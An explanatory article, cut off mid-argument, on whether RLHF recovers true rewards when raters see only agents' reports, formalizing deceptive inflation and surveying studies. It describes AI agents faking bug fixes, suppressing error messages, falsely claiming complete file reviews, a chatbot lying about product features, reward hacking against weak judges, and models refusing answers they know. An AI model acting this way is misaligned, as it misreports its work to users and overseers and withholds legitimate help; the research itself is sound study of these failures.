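# Can the true reward be recovered when raters see only reports and not outcomes?

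## What it means to recover a reward from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a learning algorithm finds a numerical score that would explain their choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. Developers have used RLHF or a variant of it on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other models. It suits tasks that are easier to judge than to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers helped them more.

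Inferring values from choices can go wrong in two ways. The learner may have too few ratings, in which case collecting more will help, or the ratings may lack information it needs, in which case more of the same kind will not. Missing information is the pressing problem when raters see only part of what the system did, such as its own report on a finished job.

### Trajectories, returns and policies

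A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of an agent, including the final outcome. The observation is the part of the run that the rater sees. For a coding agent, the trajectory includes every file it opened, every command it ran and whether the program works afterwards. The observation may be only the agent's final message.

A reward function scores each state or step by how much the rater values it. The return function gives the total for a whole trajectory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the work that put the problem of partly informed raters into mathematical form, write a trajectory as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and its return as

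G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

Here R is the reward function and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 gives a plain sum. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state. Because the agent's choices and the environment can both involve chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

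In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the programmer's formula with human comparisons in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A neural network learned a reward function from these answers while the agent trained on the network's predictions, and new clips of the agent went back to the person. The contractors who compared the clips took three to five seconds on an average pair, and the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of their time.

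The version for language models uses the same basic method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to raise the average score that the reward model gives the language model's answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the first stage.

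### From choices to returns

To get from choices to numbers, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Given two trajectories A and B, the rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic curve. If the two returns are equal, the rater picks A half the time. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. The positive number β measures how sharply the rater responds to differences in return. When β times the lead is 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and when it is 3, about 95%. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The learner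 then looks for the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable.

Real people do not choose exactly like this, and nobody in this literature thinks they do. Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the idealised case. Better raters would not fix a failure that occurs even with a rater this well behaved.

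A reward is identifiable if unlimited feedback determines it, up to differences that do not affect which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by assuming that every possible pair of clips appears in the data infinitely often and that the learner finds a reward function that fits the data perfectly. The true reward is identifiable if every such reward function has the same best policies as the true one. With unlimited data, the learner knows the exact probability of each choice, so any remaining doubt comes from the kind of feedback and not from the amount.

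The true reward can be recovered from ratings when raters see everything. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which catalogues what different kinds of feedback can and cannot determine about a reward. The argument is short and can be followed with a numerical example.

Suppose a coding agent has a bug to fix and its run can end in three ways. A genuine fix is worth 10 to the user. Leaving the code unchanged is worth 0. A faked fix, which hides the symptom but leaves the bug in place, is worth −20 because the user will build on code that does not work. With β = 0.1, a rater who sees the whole run prefers the genuine fix to no change 73.1% of the time, no change to the faked fix 88.1% of the time, and the genuine fix to the faked one 95.3% of the time.

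Now start from the percentages and forget the values. The logistic curve always rises, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, and the learner can run the formula backwards:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

This gives 10 for p = 73.1%, 20 for p = 88.1%, and 30 for p = 95.3%. The learner then picks any trajectory as a reference point, say the run with no change, and compares all the others with it. The genuine fix is worth 10 more than the reference, and the faked fix is worth 20 less. The learner cannot tell from the choices whether the reference itself is worth 0 or 500, because adding the same amount to every return leaves every difference unchanged. So the learner has the return function up to an additive constant.

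The constant does not affect how policies rank. A policy's average return is a weighted average of the returns of its possible trajectories, with weights that sum to one, so adding 500 to every return raises every policy's average by 500. A learner who does not know β recovers the returns only up to a positive multiple, but doubling every return does not change which policy has the highest average either. In the fully observed case, then, comparisons provide enough information to find the best policy.

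The result requires the comparisons to link all the trajectories into one connected network, a classical condition restated in *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly raters prefer one response to another. If the trajectories fall into two groups and nobody compares across them, each group gets its own unknown constant, and the comparisons don't determine which group is better. With language models, raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, so the condition isn't met and each prompt has its own constant. This is tolerable because the model never has to choose between prompts.

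The comparisons must also cover whole runs, or at least fragments of differing length. Knox and colleagues point out that if raters see only clips of equal length, their choices can fail to identify the best policy. In a maze, for example, each step might have a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 2 to the reward of every step raises the total for both clips in every pair by the same amount, so no choice changes. But each step now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever. Comparing a short complete run with a long one would reveal the difference.

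### Why the reward function stays open

Recovering the return of each trajectory is a weaker result than recovering the reward of each step, because many reward functions add up to the same returns and comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish between them.

The standard example is potential shaping, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced as a way to change rewards without changing the best policy. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for states where the run ends. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. In the return for a whole run, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the only remaining change is the subtraction of the starting state's potential. If all possible starting states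 have the same potential k, every return falls by k, which does not affect anyone's choices.

In the coding case, the true reward might be 0 for finding the faulty line and 10 for repairing it. With no discounting, a potential of 6 on the state "fault found" and 0 everywhere else changes these rewards to 6 and 4, which still total 10. An agent that finds the fault and then gives up gains 6 on entering that state and loses 6 on leaving it, so its total is still 0. Both reward functions give each run the same return, although the rewards arrive at different steps. Since the best policy depends on rewards only through returns, a learner can adopt either function.

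Skalse and colleagues also proved the converse. If the potential is the same in all starting states, shaping of this kind is the only change to the reward that leaves complete comparisons of whole runs unchanged, apart from changes to steps that the agent could never reach. Rewards for unreachable steps have no effect while the agent stays in the environment where the ratings were collected. In a new environment the agent may reach those steps, and the old ratings contain no information about their rewards.

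### What the rater's mistakes contribute

The argument so far depends on the rater making mistakes, because it recovers the size of a difference from how often the rater gets the comparison wrong. A rater who never made a mistake would prefer the genuine fix to no change 100% of the time, whether the fix was worth 10 or 10,000. The learner could not then invert the formula to find the size of the difference, and would learn only how the options rank.

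A ranking of whole runs is enough when actions have certain outcomes, because the agent can aim for the top-ranked run, but it is not enough under risk. Knox and colleagues show this with a small gamble. The agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing gives −10. If winning gives 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning gives 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. A rater who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so the ratings are identical even though the best policy differs.

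A Boltzmann-rational rater's choices differ between the two cases, but only slightly. At β = 1, a rater comparing the win with the safe option picks the wrong one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win pays 11, and about once in 8,000 if it pays 9. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the comparison. With that allowance, the two error rates are roughly 5.00% and 5.01%, and telling them apart would take many millions of comparisons. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. A reward can therefore be identifiable from the ratings in principle even when no realistic learner could recover it.

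There are other ways to recover sizes. Raters could compare gambles instead of outcomes, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Skalse and colleagues show that these choices determine the return function up to an added constant and a positive multiple, even if raters make no mistakes. Knox and colleagues propose that people already judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available, rather than total reward. They prove that such ratings identify the best policy even when the rater never errs, and in their experiments this model predicted people's choices better than the usual total-reward model. But the rater must know which decision was best as well as how things turned out, so this approach doesn't help when raters can't see outcomes.

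### Where full observation fails

The logistic formula contains G(A) and G(B), the true returns of two complete trajectories. Using them assumes that the rater knows everything about each run that bears on its value. This assumption failed in the project that made the method popular. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

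These raters were right to want the hand to hold the object, and they preferred the clips in which it seemed to. But the video was two-dimensional, so a hand in front of the object could look like a hand around it. The learning algorithm used their judgments of the video as if they were judgments of what had happened. OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help the raters judge depth. That worked because someone had noticed that the hand only appeared to hold the object, and because the one missing fact, the distance from the camera, was easy to supply.

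Much more is hidden from people who rate today's agents. Lang and colleagues mention users who give ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it used, and a software assistant that can discard error messages so that its log looks clean. When an agent works alone for hours and then writes a summary, people may read only the summary.

Such summaries are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review collections of files, then checked each final response against the log of what the agent had opened. All the files would have fitted into the models' working memory, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to cut corners. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even when seeing a single distinctive line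 counted as looking. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

Reports look more reliable in ordinary use, but not reliable enough to stand in safely for outcomes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session from the wider collection, a user had complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was given because each one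 began with a comment. The user discovered the failure by restarting the server. A rater who sees only messages can't run that check, and this message would have read the same if the repair had worked. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators who credit stated success may end up rewarding the report instead of the work.

In the harder version of the three-way coding example, the agent reports honestly when it has changed nothing, and it reports "done" after either kind of fix. The values and messages are invented for illustration.

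| What happened | Return | Final message |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 10 | "done" |
| Faked fix | −20 | "done" |
| No change | 0 | "no change" |

A rater who saw the whole run would supply the three percentages from before, and a learner could use them to recover every value in the table up to a constant. A rater who reads only the final message can only compare "done" with "no change". Two runs that both end in "done" look the same to this rater, who must choose between them at random even when one is worth 30 more than the other. The learner needs two differences to place three returns, but it gets only one number, which is not the value of any single run because it depends on how likely the rater thinks it is that "done" means a genuine fix.

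## What a learner infers when it ignores the rater's blind spots

A rater who reads "done" has to guess what happened. Suppose the rater in the coding example thinks that "done" means a genuine fix 80% of the time and a faked one 20% of the time. The rater then values a run that ends in "done" at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, whether the fix was genuine or faked, and a run that ends in "no change" at 0, which is correct. Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare averages of this kind. Otherwise, their raters are Boltzmann-rational, as in the fully observed case.

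### Beliefs and apparent value

A rater belief is the set of probabilities that a rater gives to the possible trajectories after seeing an observation. The belief matrix, written B, collects these beliefs in a table with one row per observation and one column per trajectory. For the coding example it looks like this:

| Observation | Genuine fix | Faked fix | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "done" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
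| "no change" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of the belief matrix B sums to 1. An observation's apparent value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the return of that column's trajectory. In matrix notation, B·G lists the apparent values of all observations, where G is the vector of returns. The beliefs need not be accurate or even sensible. If a rater completely trusts every "done", the row for "done" has a 1 under "genuine fix" and a 0 under "faked fix".

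The observation return of a trajectory is the value it appears to have to a rater who sees only its observation. If trajectory s produces the observation O(s), then

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

The rater's choices follow the same logistic formula as before, with G_obs in place of G. This assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning the same trajectory always produces the same observation.

### What naive learning recovers

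Naive reward learning assumes that the rater saw the whole trajectory, so the learner inverts the original formula to infer rewards from the rater's choices. With β = 0.1, the rater in the example prefers "done" to "no change" 59.9% of the time, and the learner computes a difference of 4, whether the fix reported as "done" was genuine or faked. The rater chooses at random between the two kinds of fix, so the learner concludes that they are equally good.

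In general, inverting the formula now gives differences in G_obs instead of differences in true return, so the learner recovers the observation return of every trajectory, up to an additive constant. Even unlimited data would not correct this mistake. They would not reveal it either, because the choices fit the learner's formula perfectly if the learner can assign any return to each trajectory. If chance affected what the rater saw, the choice probabilities would be averages over several points on the logistic curve, and inverting them would no longer give G_obs exactly.

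This loss of information is easy to miss. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) injected faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a language model judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same for the faulty and original runs. For these types, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the correct originals just as often. Without the originals for comparison, those rates would look like partial detection.

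Reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy for average observation return, J_obs, when it should optimize for average true return, J. Suppose an honest attempt at the bug succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise ends in a truthful "no change". Its true return averages 7, but its observation return averages only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Faking the fix always produces "done", which has an observation return of 4, so the trained agent will fake every fix, at a true return of −20 each.

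The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the raters' comparisons, but Lang and colleagues point out that it still converges to a policy that maximises an implicit reward, the one that best matches those comparisons. If the raters saw only part of each run, the return that matches their choices is again G_obs.

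Ignoring the blind spots does no harm if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and updates perfectly on each observation. If the rater knows that the agent fakes 20% of the fixes it reports as "done", the rater overrates the faked ones and underrates the genuine ones, and the errors cancel on average. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J, though they consider this case unrealistic. The rater's beliefs would have to change with every change of policy, and training changes the policy constantly. If the agent started faking every fix while the rater still believed the rate was 20%, the average return would be −20, but the rater would still judge it to be 4.

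### How a worse policy can look better

The rater in the example overrates a faked fix by 24 and underrates a genuine one by 6. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a trajectory, E⁺, as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any trajectory, so apparent value is always true value plus E⁺ minus E⁻. Averaging over the runs of a policy π gives

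J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The main theorem follows by subtraction. Let π* be a policy with the highest true return and π_obs the policy that naive learning selects. Suppose that π_obs looks better than π* but is truly worse. Writing the identity for both policies and rearranging gives

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

The first bracket on the right is positive because π_obs looks better than π*, and the second is positive because π* is actually better. The left side must therefore be positive, so at least one of its brackets is too. This means raters overrate π_obs more than they overrate π*, or underrate π_obs less than they underrate π*, or both.

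Lang and colleagues call a policy deceptively inflating if it has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the raters. A policy overjustifies if it has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower true return. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting past work, so the adviser is better informed but there is no time to plan the next step.

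Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception from the philosophical literature, the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent that has only learned which actions score well can meet this definition without wanting to mislead anyone.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem quantitatively. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J. From the best policy to the one that looks best, the evaluation error must rise by at least as much as the true return falls. This also limits how much true return naive learning can lose. If raters never misjudge any policy's average return by more than 2 in either direction, the loss is at most 4.

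The theorem applies only when the selected policy is actually worse, and knowing how much raters overrate a policy does not show whether a better one was available. In a small example from Lang and colleagues, the best action looks better than it is, and naive learning picks it. In another, the selected action is better than it looks, but the agent passes over an even better action because raters confuse that one with a disaster.

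Lang and colleagues show that in some cases raters cannot fix this by changing how they answer, for example by marking down anything they cannot check. Imagine an agent that can aim for one of three end states, X, Y or Z. Raters cannot tell Y from Z, and an agent that aims for Z occasionally lands in X by accident. If the ratings favour X, the agent aims for X, and if they favour the appearance that Y and Z share, it aims for Y, which produces that appearance every time. No pattern of answers gives the agent a reason to choose Z, even if Z is by far the best.

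### Installing software with and without error messages

Lang and colleagues' main example has an agent install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software for running computations on it. The rater sees only the log. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. The log shows a successful installation in either case, but it shows a failed one only if the agent has left the error messages on.

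The drivers add 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes not being told. Let r = 1, and let the attempt succeed with probability 0.5.

When a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. If the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure, is 0.5, they value such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

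| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | drivers only | −5 | −2 |

Installing openly gives 11 or −4 with equal chances, so it is worth 3.5. It also looks worth 3.5 because the rater sees both outcomes. Suppressing the error messages gives 11 or −5 with equal chances, so it is worth 3. But the hidden failure looks like −2, so suppression looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Stopping is worth 1 and looks worth −2. Naive learning therefore selects suppression. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for installing openly, so this is deceptive inflation. Li and colleagues' inequality also holds, because the evaluation error rises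 by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5.

The rater here is fairly wary and already thinks a silent log is as likely as not to conceal a failure. To see how wary a rater would have to be, write q for the suspicion. The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so the success probability drops out of the comparison. An open failure looks worth −4. A hidden one looks worth 1 − q(5 + r), because the rater starts from the 1 for the drivers and subtracts the cost of a hidden failure in proportion to the suspicion. Hiding looks better whenever

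1 − q(5 + r) > −4, which means q < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so naive learning selects open installation only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The threshold falls as the rater's dislike of hidden failures grows, to 50% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 20.

The trained agent always attempts the installation, so a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure. A rater who knew this would have a suspicion of 1 and would prefer the open policy. The example goes wrong because the rater still allows for an agent that sometimes stops without attempting it.

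If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but naive learning never selects it, no matter how suspicious the rater is. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Suppressing errors produces the same log after a failure and a visible success otherwise, so it looks better than stopping as long as success is possible.

Lang and colleagues confirmed the calculation by training a reward model on a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the eight possible trajectories. With a success probability of 0.5, a penalty of 1 and a suspicion of 0.5, the resulting policy suppressed errors in all ten training runs. When they varied the penalty and the suspicion, the policy switched where the formula predicts. A learner that knew the rater's suspicion would still lack information here, because the ratings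 do not determine the separate values of success with and without suppression.

Training on reports could create the same incentive for real agents. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may give a lower score to a report that admits to incomplete work than to one that claims to have covered everything. Training would then penalise the admission, just as the rater in the example marks down the visible error.

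### Evidence from language models

The theorem follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can show whether training in practice produces policies that look better but are worse, and whether limits on what the rater sees cause this.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The rewards for answers came from models of human judgment, and the rewards for programs came from the two simplest tests of each program. People then judged the results, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Their approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The rate at which they accepted wrong work rose by 24.1 points in one version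 of the story task and by 18.3 points in programming.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original study's code. They found that in the story task the reward model had never seen the story. The language model had seen only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough to determine the answer. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. For one version of the story task, they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward also rose.

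When they removed the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the study with people.

This matters because the theorem compares the policy that looks best with a better one the agent could have followed. A model without access to the story does not have a much better policy available, and it can score higher only by sounding persuasive. The story task is therefore weak evidence about agents that know more than their raters.

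A shopping experiment comes much closer to the theorem's assumptions. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues gave a chatbot a table of prices and features for three products, which the customer could not see. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and picked the better of two conversations before learning whether the product met its needs. Buying nothing counted as 0, an unsuitable product as −1, and a suitable one as up to 1, depending on the price. During training, the customer's satisfaction rose while the true value of its purchases fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had 8K, when neither did.

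Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained by DPO on immediate ratings. These participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the average value of their purchases was −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Once they learned what they had bought, the average rating fell to 2.65, and 64% of the buyers regretted their purchase. Their first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had done.

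The chatbot could read the table, so ignorance is a much weaker explanation here than in the story task. The result, obtained with DPO, also fits Lang and colleagues' argument that dropping the reward model does not help. Their theory assumes that observations depend only on what happened in the environment, but the customers in this experiment judged mostly by the chatbot's own words. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they trained language models to win over simulated audiences, with sales rising by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

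Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check the answers and train a second model on correct ones for comparison. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model answer school-level problems in a format that left it little room to reason. The same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's overrating did not grow. This suggests that the judge's ratings, rather than the training method alone, caused the overrating to grow in the first run.

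If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, Zhou's measure of the gap, acceptance rate minus accuracy, follows the identity from the theorem. It equals the share of answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. The gap therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was much smaller when the model had room to reason and got most problems right.

The judge's blind spot in this experiment came mostly from failing to use information it had. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute. The identity still applies because it holds for any beliefs, including those of a judge that doesn't use its evidence. But such errors are easier to fix than errors about runs that look identical.

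Theorems about the best-looking policy do not describe how training approaches it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that saw the written solution but not the hidden reasoning. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, and peaked at 72.6%. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%.

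Optimising against limited ratings thus helped at first but did harm when it continued for too long. Kenton and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the correct answers, whereas a developer who has only the ratings sees the reward keep improving.

Raters can also make a model worse by underrating its correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict AI judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions outside its training set, the model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before. When a judge rejects most correct answers of this kind, refusing scores higher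 on average than answering correctly, although a correct answer should score twice as much as a refusal.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by copying another set of the judge's verdicts and changing only those on the twelve answers. The model refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. By contrast, the model mostly repeated rewarded wrong answers only on the questions where it had earned the reward. The theorem does not account for this difference because it assumes enough data to learn the apparent value of every run, whereas a real learner has to generalise from a few. The model still knew most of the capitals it had refused. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them.

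## What unlimited ratings leave undetermined

The naive learner errs because it uses the wrong formula, so the obvious remedy is belief-aware reward learning, which interprets each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. This requires the belief matrix B, and we assume for now that the learner has B exactly, although no real learner does.

In the training Lang and colleagues describe, the learner adjusts a reward function until it predicts the rater's choices, as in ordinary reward learning. But it multiplies the returns by B before predicting the choices, so that the predictions depend on apparent values. This corrects the formula but may still not recover the true return function, because several return functions can predict the same choices.

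### One equation for two unknown values

Suppose a fairly trusting rater believes that "done" means a genuine fix 90% of the time and a faked one 10% of the time. This rater values "done" at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Take "no change", which hides nothing, as the reference point with a value of 0. The ratings then give the learner a single equation:

0.9 · G(genuine) + 0.1 · G(faked) = 7

Many pairs of values solve it.

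| Value of a genuine fix | Value of a faked fix | Apparent value of "done" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.3 + 0.7 = 7 |
| 2 | 52 | 1.8 + 5.2 = 7 |

A return function is feedback-compatible if it would have produced exactly the ratings observed. All three rows are feedback-compatible, and an agent trained on the last one would fake every fix. Lang and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the true values are. If two of three available actions look the same to the rater, and the rater gives each a nonzero probability, then some feedback-compatible return function ranks the worse of the two above the other two actions.

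The middle row is the naive learner's answer. Naive learning gives the same value to all runs that share an observation, so any weighted average over those runs is also that value. The naive answer therefore predicts every rating perfectly under the corrected formula too, as long as the rater considers only runs that could have produced the observation. Knowing the rater's beliefs does not by itself rule out the conclusion the learner would have reached without knowing them.

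### The ambiguity theorem

Lang and colleagues describe exactly which return functions are feedback-compatible. Their theorem uses two ideas from linear algebra.

The kernel of B is the set of changes to the return function that B maps to zero. Lowering the return of the genuine fix by 8 and raising that of the faked one by 72 is such a change, because 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 72 = 0. Adding it to the first row of the table gives the last row. A change is in the kernel if its weighted gains and losses cancel in every row of the belief matrix, so that no observation looks better or worse to the rater.

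The second idea is the image of Γ, the matrix that turns a reward function into a return function by adding up the discounted rewards along each trajectory. The image is the set of all return functions that some reward function can produce, and it can exclude many return functions. If repairing one bug adds 5 to the return and repairing another adds 3, then a run that repairs both must gain 8, so a return function in which it gains 20 is outside the image.

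The ambiguity is the overlap of the two sets, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The theorem is that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return function, G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant.

For the proof, suppose first that G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as G. As in the fully observed case, equal probabilities mean equal differences, this time in apparent value. For any two observations o and o′,

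(B·G̃)(o) − (B·G̃)(o′) = (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)

If o′ is fixed and o varies, the apparent values under G̃ and G must differ by the same constant c at every observation, so B·G̃ − B·G = c. Each row of B sums to 1, so B·c = c. Therefore B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, and the change G′ = G̃ − G − c is in the kernel of B.

It is also in the image of Γ, because G̃, G and the constant c all come from reward functions, and so do sums and differences of such return functions. The constant comes from giving every state the same suitable reward, which adds c to every run.

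Conversely, adding G′ leaves every apparent value unchanged, and adding c raises them all by the same amount. The differences between apparent values stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too, which completes the proof. If the ambiguity contains only the zero function, the ratings determine the true returns up to a constant. This is the case when the rater sees everything, because B is then the identity matrix, whose kernel contains only zero, and the theorem reduces to the fully observed result.

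Potential shaping also leaves every rating unchanged, but it only moves reward between the steps of a run, so it never affects the best policy. The ambiguity here is in the returns themselves, and two return functions compatible with the same feedback can lead to opposite policies.

Unlimited ratings can leave the separate values of genuine and fake fixes undetermined, but this ambiguity is not always dangerous. If one in ten of the fixes reported as "done" is fake whatever the agent does, every policy's average return depends on those two values only through their 9-to-1 weighted average, which the ratings do determine. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the agent can change the proportion of fakes, for example by choosing to fake a fix.

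A belief-aware learner can do worse than a naive one. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two actions look the same and are equally good, while a third looks different and is better. Suppose their values are 0, 0 and 1. Naive learning gets all three right. But if the rater thinks the two identical-looking actions are equally likely, values of 5, −5 and 1 fit the ratings just as well, and a belief-aware learner that settles on them picks the first action instead of the third. Which values it settles on depends on its starting point and on any preferences built into the algorithm, because the ratings are the same either way.

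The ambiguity depends on B and Γ but not on the true returns, as Lang and Forré (2025) point out in a later, more general paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could therefore work out, before collecting any ratings, what they would leave undetermined.

### Why beliefs have to vary

Now suppose the agent sometimes writes "should be fixed" instead of "done". The rater gives this weaker report only a 50% chance of meaning a genuine fix, and so values it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. The learner has two equations:

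0.9 · G(genuine) + 0.1 · G(faked) = 7

0.5 · G(genuine) + 0.5 · G(faked) = −5

Multiplying the first equation by 10 and the second by 2 gives 9 · G(genuine) + G(faked) = 70 and G(genuine) + G(faked) = −10. Subtracting leaves 8 · G(genuine) = 80, so a genuine fix is worth 10 and a faked one −20. The learner has recovered both values even though the rater never knew for certain which kind of fix was made.

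The information comes from the difference between the two beliefs. Subtracting the original equations shows how:

G(genuine) − G(faked) = (7 − (−5)) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 12 / 0.4 = 30

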